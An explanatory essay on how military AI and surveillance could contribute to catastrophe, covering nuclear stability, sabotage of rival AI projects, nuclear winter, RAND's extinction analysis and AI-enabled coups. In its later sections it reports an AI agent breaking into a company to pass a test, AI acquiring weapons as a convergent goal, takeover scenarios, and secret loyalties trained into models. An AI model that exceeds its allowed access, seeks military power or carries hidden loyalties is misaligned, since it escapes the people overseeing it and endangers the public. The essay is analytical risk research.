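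Russia has already responded in some of these ways, apparently without waiting for proof. Around 2000, it planned to scrap its big silo missiles and rely more on mobile ones, but it later invested in the Sarmat, a large silo missile with several warheads. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to fear that the United States might learn to destroy mobile launchers. A missile in a known silo is unlikely to survive an attack unless it is launched before the attack hits, so they regard the decision as close to adopting launch on warning. In 2015, Russia also revealed a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to get past American defences and destroy a coastal target.

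This is better evidence of real fear than a joint statement, since governments can issue statements just to embarrass a rival. But the motive is still inferred, and Russia may have wanted big missiles for other reasons, including prestige and the interests of its weapons industry.

An early attack would usually be a mistake for the threatened side, even though people often describe its position as "use it or lose it". A weaker country that fires first can't disarm its enemy, so it turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one. By the rule above, its leader should wait until he is almost sure that an attack is coming. The danger is that a bad warning, or months of one-sided intelligence, might make him that sure.

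Doubt about whether the technology works should also restrain the stronger side. An attacker has to be confident that a disarming strike will succeed, while a defender has to worry even if it only might. For a long period, then, one government would fear a strike that the other wasn't confident enough to launch. RAND's workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI makes a new capability possible, when people understand its limits least.

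Some of the same technology could calm these fears. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that it may provide new ways to deceive a rival and make communication and warning more robust. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* adds that satellites can ease fears of an impending attack in peacetime and could count missiles for a treaty. A monthly satellite count of launchers is useful for arms control without providing the minute-by-minute tracking that would help a rival destroy them.

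### Threatening a rival's AI project

Governments may also fear that a rival's AI will bring lasting dominance, even if the rival has no missile-tracking system yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes managing this fear through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

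Their argument begins with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first country to build it might invent ways to neutralize every other country's nuclear deterrent, such as a missile shield or a means of finding submarines and mobile launchers. It might also lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they wouldn't wait for it to happen.

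The rivals would have a good chance of stopping it, because a huge data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the cost into hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that expects sabotage, the argument goes, won't try to dominate the others in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists. They set out possible attacks in order of severity:

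| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the developers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and suggest several ways to avoid them. Governments would make the steps clear to each other in advance, improve their cyber weapons, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

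Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with secure nuclear weapons can wait until it has been hit and then retaliate, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival's project succeeds, and it may not know how close that is. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but two governments could honestly disagree about whether a training run is a bid for dominance. Pimpale lists sabotage as an option for a country that has fallen behind, and says it works only if applied early. The need to act early gives a worried government a reason to act on weak evidence.

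The milder steps may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the best-protected AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The proposal would lose the steps that make it look safe. This isn't certain, though, because AI that finds weaknesses in software would help attackers too.

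Putting data centres in remote places would save lives if somebody bombed them. It could also make bombing easier to order, much as losing a drone seems to matter less than losing a crew. The country attacked might retaliate anyway, particularly if it had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leaders and thinkers have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both went on to build large arsenals. These cases show that the temptation to strike first is real, but that a government may decide to live with a rival's dangerous new technology when stopping it could mean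 war.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might push a government into such an attack. The newsletter Import AI, discussing their research, stresses that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. If so, speeches that promise permanent supremacy through AI could add to the danger long before anyone builds a powerful system.

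The strongest reply to these objections is that frightened governments might sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would then be safer than improvised attacks. This is a good argument for inspections, which don't require anyone to threaten data centres with missiles.

Critics have proposed less aggressive ways to reduce the fear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND has published a strategy called "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. But some of those defences could alarm the rival, especially if they included a missile shield.

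## Could a war made more likely by AI kill most people, or everyone?

A large nuclear war could kill most people, probably more through hunger than through the explosions. The death toll depends heavily on how much smoke from burning cities would rise high enough to block sunlight for years, which scientists still dispute. Extinction is much less likely. Researchers at RAND looked for ways AI could kill everyone and found none that used nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out extinction from engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases. Military AI could also add to the danger indirectly, by rushing AI development or by providing weapons that a hostile AI system could seize.

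### Deaths from the bombs and deaths from hunger

A nuclear explosion burns people, starts fires and knocks down buildings. An explosion near the ground also throws up radioactive debris, which comes down as fallout. The most dangerous fallout lands nearby within about a day. Most deaths from these effects would be in the countries attacked, but a famine could reach countries that took no part in the war.

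In 2022, a team of mostly university scientists estimated both kinds of death for wars of six sizes. The first five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, 4,400 nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
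| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. The shares differ between wars with the same number of weapons because the weapons in the later rows are more powerful.

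Even the largest war in the table directly kills only about 5% of people, below the 10% that counts as a global catastrophe here. Famine passes that threshold in the second row, where the war involves 250 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The two death tolls shouldn't be added together, because the scientists didn't subtract the people killed in the war before estimating famine deaths. The famine estimates also leave out the effects of fallout.

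### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is the name for the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war. It would develop in five steps:

1. Heat and blast start fires across a city, and the fires may merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air.
2. The fires produce soot, and the column carries some of it upwards. Rain soon washes out soot in the lower atmosphere. Soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
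3. The soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight, so less reaches the ground.
4. The land cools quickly and rainfall drops. Damage to the ozone layer also lets in more ultraviolet light.
5. Crops fail or grow poorly for several years, and countries that still have food may stop exporting it.

In the 2022 estimates, the smallest war cools farmland by an average of 1.5°C at the worst point and cuts output of the main crops by 7%. The largest war cools farmland by 14.8°C and cuts output by about 90%. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age.

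The famine figures also depend on what people do with the remaining food. The table assumes that international food trade stops, stores run out in the first year, and farmers give half their animals' grain to people. If people ate all the animals' grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. This is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but the calculation shows that many of the 2.5 billion deaths in that row would be avoidable.

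The estimates leave out emergency foods such as seaweed, and changes such as planting hardier crops. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would worsen the famine. Preparation could help. Researchers who ran a crop model at Penn State recommend assembling "agricultural resilience kits" in advance, according to *Simulating the unthinkable* (2025).

### How much soot would rise?

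The main scientific dispute is about the second step. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found only modest, regional effects on the climate. Other groups had predicted years of global cooling and mass famine from the same kind of war. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* attributes the difference mainly to assumptions about how the fires burn and how high the smoke goes.

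Smoke from the large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. This shows that sunlight can lift smoke that high, but it is only a partial test of what would happen after a war. Those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table, and concrete cities burn differently from forests.

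Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the studies largely agree the world would cool if a lot of soot got that high. He also finds that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. A severe nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back, so the laboratories have an interest in the answer. This is a reason to check their work closely, but it doesn't make them wrong about fires, and Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

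The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't pick one existing model as the best. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn and how people would respond. It also judged that the uncertainty grows at each step from the war to its effects. It recommended running different models on the same scenarios to find where their results differ. A UN scientific panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

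The review also suggests that the last row of the table describes an unusually large war. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, partly because it assumes that each country would hold back half its stockpile. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than in any of the India-Pakistan wars. Attacks on missile silos in open country would produce less soot than attacks on cities, so this figure may be too high.

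Famine is a serious concern even if the 2022 estimate for the largest war is probably wrong. If the estimate has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and nobody starves otherwise, the expected number of famine deaths is about 530 million, compared with 360 million deaths from the explosions.

### Could nuclear weapons kill everyone?

In the table's worst case, there would be enough food for about 1.4 billion people at the end of the second year. More would die later, since the cold would last for about a decade. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their population, but Australia and New Zealand would do much better, partly because wheat would keep growing in Australia.

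*Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, a bleaker article from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that a decade of ice-age temperatures would starve most people. It questions whether the survivors could live in a radioactive and toxic environment, but calls extinction "debatable". For extinction, the war's effects would have to kill everyone in every fishing village and every group with a large store of food, and no published model shows how that would happen.

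RAND reached a similar conclusion in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

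The team started by assuming that the AI controlled all the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, because there are too many people and they are too spread out, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

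### Disease, greenhouse gases and RAND's four conditions

Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

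The most surprising scenario was extreme global warming caused by industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The difficulty would be hiding the factories. They would have to make and release 10 million tonnes a year to reach 300 million tonnes in 30 years. In 2018, scientists noticed an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, so they would probably notice emissions more than 700 times larger. Governments would then have to stop the emissions.

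According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- an objective that involves causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep going without people once society has collapsed

He thinks that developers could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but that using it to cause extinction would be immensely hard. If each condition had a 10% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. They probably aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to persuade people and hide its plans may also be clever enough to seize factories and run them. If an AI that met any one of the last three conditions always met the other two, the chance would be 1 in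 100. The 10% figure is invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, a mistaken launch or an unintended escalation could kill billions of people but would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

### Objections to RAND's method

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that RAND looked for a sudden attack when the real danger is a permanent loss of control. An AI that already ruled the world could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It would be in no hurry, so being on a remote island would only delay a survivor's death. This is a good objection to the idea that isolated communities would save humanity. But it assumes that the AI has already taken over, which RAND's conditions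 about control and persuasion make difficult.

Another objection is that three people can't list everything a much more intelligent system might think of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The objection applies more strongly to RAND's general conclusion, since failing to find a fourth method doesn't show that there isn't one. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is less affected because it depends on counting warheads and people.

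Experiments can't settle the matter either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test directly whether AI would cause extinction, and that even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if the risk is real. We therefore have to rely on theory, and RAND's approach has the advantage of naming specific obstacles that other people can check.

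### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which experts and "superforecasters" estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events in the near future. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median answers, with experts answering on their own subject:

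| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was unlikely to lead to extinction. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough chance that it would, which is 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and their chance of extinction following one was almost four times as high.

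They disagreed even more about disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's results to calculate the annual chance of an engineered pandemic in a future period when people can make such pathogens. The chance is 0.08% based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.58% based on the experts'. If such a pandemic happened, the chance of extinction would be 0.2% based on the superforecasters' answers and 3.9% based on the experts', about twenty times higher.

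Several things could explain the gap. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers studying it, which would make experts too worried on average. But experts also know about mechanisms outsiders might miss. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before. This works well for elections but badly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Their good record also comes from questions settled within a year or two. The two groups discussed their reasoning for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their views barely converged.

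In 2024 the institute published a survey about a smaller disaster, a nuclear event that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. If the risk stayed constant, 1% by 2045 would mean about 3.6% by 2100. That is slightly lower than the 4% that the 2022 superforecasters gave for a war at least 80 times as deadly, even though the smaller disaster should be at least as likely. The estimates came from different panels, but estimates this unstable should be given little weight.

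*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* estimates the risk from past war deaths instead of opinions. The author fits statistical curves to the deadliest years and extends them to the point where everyone dies. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. It reaches 5.02% at the 95th percentile, which the author rejects as far too high, but is "astronomically low" when the curve is fitted only to the worst years. The lower estimate assumes that future wars will resemble past ones, and no past war caused a nuclear winter.

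None of these forecasts isolates the effect of military AI. Someone could accept the experts' 8% and believe that AI contributes almost none of that risk, or half of it.

### Less time for testing

Military competition is a risk factor because it can push governments to use AI before they understand it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that if an uncontrolled AI race between two nuclear states became military, a first strike would be more likely. Such a race could also leave less time for testing, even if nobody planned a strike.

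Suppose a warning program has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 trials. A team that runs 3,000 trials has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the government allows only 300 trials because a rival is making progress, the chance drops to 26%.

Cutting testing short could cause a catastrophe only if it misses a fault in a system that can do great harm, and nobody catches the fault later. Longer testing must also have been able to find the fault, which rules out faults that appear only in a real war. Armies have their own reasons to test, since a faulty weapon may kill their own troops, but they have much less reason to test for harm to other countries.

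Competition could matter even more for the most advanced AI, if governments want it for military advantage. Developers might then have months instead of years to check whether a system has aims they didn't intend. This risk depends on more assumptions, because the system would have to be capable enough to escape control, and developers would have to be able to fix its aims if they had the extra time. But it is one of the few ways military rivalry could contribute to extinction without a war.

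### A war that breaks off cooperation

A conventional war could also leave the world less able to deal with other dangers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to today's safe uses. Governments at war with each other could hardly keep such an agreement, because neither side would believe the other's promises or want foreign inspectors in its data centres. War might also keep governments from sharing virus samples during an outbreak.

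The war would matter in this way only if the cooperation would otherwise have existed and worked, and if the other danger arrived before the countries made peace. Rivals sometimes cooperate anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, though they weren't fighting each other directly.

### State biological weapons

In RAND's pathogen scenario, a hostile AI is responsible, but a government could build the same weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and argues that AI will make this easier for others. It focuses mainly on terrorists. A state laboratory already has skilled staff, so it might need AI less for basic instructions than for help designing a pathogen that is deadlier or harder to treat.

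The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended there because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but a contagious engineered virus might have kept spreading.

Governments have a strong reason not to build a disease that would also kill their own people. A global catastrophe from such a disease therefore requires an accident, a false belief that a vaccine will protect their people, or leaders who expect to lose everything. For AI to be a cause, it must also make a real difference to the weapon, which is hard to check because the programmes are secret.

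### An AI system that takes control of weapons

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would have reason to acquire military power whatever its final aim. For example, people might switch off an AI that aimed to prove theorems, or a rival AI might take its computers, so it would prove more theorems if it could defend itself or threaten its opponents. Turchin and Denkenberger think even a benevolent AI might reason this way.

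The Hugging Face break-in is modest evidence that AI agents seek access they weren't given when it helps them achieve another goal. But breaking into a company to pass a test is very different from planning to take control of an army.

The argument assumes that the AI pursues a long-term aim, that this aim conflicts with what people want, and that the AI can take over weapons before anyone stops it. Military AI is most relevant to the third assumption. RAND lists control of physical systems among the things an AI seeking human extinction would need, and a military that connects its weapons to AI may already have provided some of that control. Another RAND paper warns that ordinary robots could also provide it, since a software update might turn millions of them against their owners. It adds that existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

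*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which an AI had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The participants wanted more resilient infrastructure, ways to analyse the attack quickly and a response plan written before the crisis. Because the exercises began after the takeover, they can't show how likely one is, but they can reveal what governments would lack if it happened.

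An AI that still needed people to run power stations and replace broken computers would have a good reason to keep them alive, so it might use captured weapons for blackmail before resorting to extermination. If people could never regain control, this would be an existential catastrophe even if very few had died.

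## How could AI surveillance lead to catastrophe without a war?

AI surveillance could cause a catastrophe in peacetime by helping a government rule permanently, find people it wants to kill, or seize power with very few followers. Permanent rule would be the worst of these, since humanity could lose most of its future even if few people died. But monitoring alone probably couldn't make a regime permanent. Facial recognition seems to reduce protest in China somewhat, but past totalitarian regimes ended mainly through war or because new leaders lost faith in them.

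### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of life, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mostly wants to stay in power. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian governments haven't lasted longer, and he rules out popular revolt as the reason. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even though millions of their people starved. Hitler had no serious opposition at home and fell because he started a war he couldn't win.

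Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened under later leaders. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands. The Soviet Union collapsed after the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks leaders lost faith in the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has, but it will learn more slowly than its neighbours and may become too weak to resist them.

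A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no freer country to envy or fear. Caplan estimated the chance that one will emerge within 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
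| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These are guesses, but they show that his worry depends much more on political unification than on technology. If the second and third rows were the only possible futures, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government.

### Could AI catch a disillusioned successor?

Caplan wrote that better surveillance "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need for better surveillance. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and he expected brain scans or genetic tests to be better than surveillance at finding them.

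AI may weaken this argument. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people, but they still couldn't listen to everyone. A language model could read every message that every official sends, and compare what a rising politician tells his friends with what he says in public. That might expose some sceptics before they reached the top. It wouldn't expose someone who kept quiet, or someone who changed his mind after taking office, as Gorbachev may have.

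China already digitally monitors its own low-level staff. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026), describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 government contracts. Many Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who visit households and settle disputes before they turn into protests. These workers now carry phones that track their movements, and they have to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored their grid workers this way had fewer protests. According to *Under Watchful Eyes*, the workers can also lose points and pay if they fail in their duties.

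This monitoring is designed to catch lazy workers rather than disloyal ministers. But it addresses an old weakness of dictatorships, that the people assigned to watch others may not bother to do it.

More advanced AI might remove the need for a trustworthy successor. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable AI could preserve a founder's aims after his death and enforce them indefinitely, with backup copies in case one failed. That would solve the succession problem far more completely than surveillance could, but it requires AI that can govern a country as well as monitor it.

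### Why some count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an inescapable dystopia belongs in the same category as extinction. Extinction is terrible partly because it prevents everything later generations might have done, and a regime that never ended could prevent most of that too. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might even be worse than extinction. He also notes that drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile, and that the regime might then need little violence. Whether such a world would be worse than extinction depends a good deal on how its people experienced their lives.

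The word "permanent" is very demanding, though. If a regime has the same chance of collapsing every year,

chance of lasting n years = (1 − yearly chance of collapse)ⁿ

A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance rises to 37%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million. Surveillance that made a dictatorship ten times as stable would be dreadful for the people living under it and for their grandchildren, but it wouldn't come close to lock-in.

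### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence on whether AI strengthens a dictatorship. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with a database of almost three million government contracts, which showed when local police and other security agencies had bought facial recognition. Places with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next.

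That makes the effect on protest hard to measure. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather. They had a program pick out the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that best predicted unrest, particularly on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. In their main version it did:

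effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI stock

The quantities are in standard deviations, a measure of how far a place is from the average. In a place with an average stock of police AI, the weather's effect on unrest is 0.92. One standard deviation more AI lowers it to 0.69, which removes about a quarter of the extra unrest due to the weather, not a quarter of all unrest.

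Two checks make the result more convincing. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local governments. Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather either. But the statistical evidence is only moderately strong. Two of the four versions of the analysis are significant at the usual 5% level, and the other two only at the 10% level. Police also didn't buy the software at random, so some unmeasured difference between places could still affect the result. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

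Surveillance cameras had no effect by themselves, but combining them with facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by at least half. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer conference paper from August 2026, found a similar pattern. It used 8.2 million street photographs to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the total number of protests in a city. They discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. Facial recognition probably makes the difference because police can use it to identify organisers and visit them before the next protest.

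Surveillance's effect on everyday obedience may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) examined two surveillance schemes in China that happened to coincide with national surveys. People complied more with the authorities when the surveillance was new, but less as they got used to it, and adding more surveillance didn't restore the initial effect.

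### False alarms, evasion and bad data

Searching a large population for a few people produces many false matches, as happened with Lavender. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this will always cause trouble for dictators. If software that is 99% accurate scans a million people to find ten serious threats, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police check every case, they lose the speed that made AI attractive. If they punish everyone flagged, they make new enemies. If they raise the score needed to flag someone, they miss more of the real opponents.

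People also learn to evade the software by wearing masks, using code words or leaving their phones at home. Officials distort the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. This worked, but people also learned that officials could use the codes for political purposes. Nationwide protests against Covid controls broke out later that year.

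Better AI won't eliminate false alarms, but the argument holds only if a government minds making them. False alarms do little to deter a government that is willing to lock up 10,000 innocent people to catch ten opponents, particularly if most of the 10,000 belong to a minority that the rest of the country fears.

Iran is a stronger case against the power of surveillance. Its government used AI cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf rules, but many women kept breaking them. The cameras also didn't prevent the largest protests since 1979, which millions of people joined in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by shooting protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000. The government didn't need the cameras to crush the uprising, but it did need men who would fire into a crowd.

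### Records that help killers find their victims

In January 1941, the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register, and almost all did. Dutch officials added the information to an excellent population register, and in Amsterdam they drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The Nazis and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France, where records were worse.

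Records aren't the only explanation for that gap. The SS had more power in the Netherlands, and Jews had fewer places to hide in a flat, crowded country. Further east, the killers often managed without a register. In September 1941, German forces in Kyiv put up notices ordering the city's Jews to assemble, then shot more than 33,000 of them in two days at Babi Yar. The Dutch register therefore aided the genocide but didn't cause it, though it probably made the killing much more thorough.

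In Rwanda, Belgian colonial officials introduced identity cards that stated each holder's ethnic group. During the genocide of 1994, which killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, soldiers and militiamen at roadblocks demanded these cards and killed people whose cards were marked "Tutsi". People without cards weren't safe either, since the killers might take a missing card as proof that someone was Tutsi. The cards mattered most on the roads, among strangers, because in the villages neighbours already knew who was Tutsi and some local officials had drawn up lists.

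Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to detain. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found that it instructed officials to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity. According to leaked government documents that a consortium of journalists published later that year, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent about two-thirds of them to camps or criminal detention.

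Surveillance contributed more directly here than it did in Rwanda, because many of these people might have remained free if the software hadn't flagged them. But China's leaders decided to build the camps. Researchers often estimate that a million or more people passed through them. China calls the camps vocational training centres. The US government calls the campaign genocide, largely because of forced birth control, but there is no good evidence of mass killing. The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide both happened during wars, but Xinjiang shows that a modern state can sort a whole population and detain a large part of it in peacetime.

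AI could make such killing harder to escape. In March 1943, the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed about 15% of its cards. A modern government could keep copies of its data in several places. Even without a register, it could use software to guess people's religion or ethnic group from their names, faces, friends and movements. The software would make mistakes, but a government intent on genocide might not care.

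None of this makes a global catastrophe likely by this route. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. The threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 820 million people. Only India and China have populations that large, and either government would have to kill more than half of its own people to reach it. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodians, the highest share for any totalitarian regime. A purely domestic genocide could be among the worst crimes in history and still fall far short of the threshold, unless a world government committed it.

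### Seizing power without loyal soldiers

Even a government that can identify every protester needs somebody to arrest them. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) points out that crushing a protest is riskier than preventing it, partly because the army may refuse to help. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the East German security forces held back. The regime fell soon afterwards, despite all the information the Stasi had collected. In August 1991, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

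Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. Anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to keep the country running. If AI can do those jobs, a handful of people might be enough. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
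- Somebody at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which the government then installs in its weapons and offices. If the model helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

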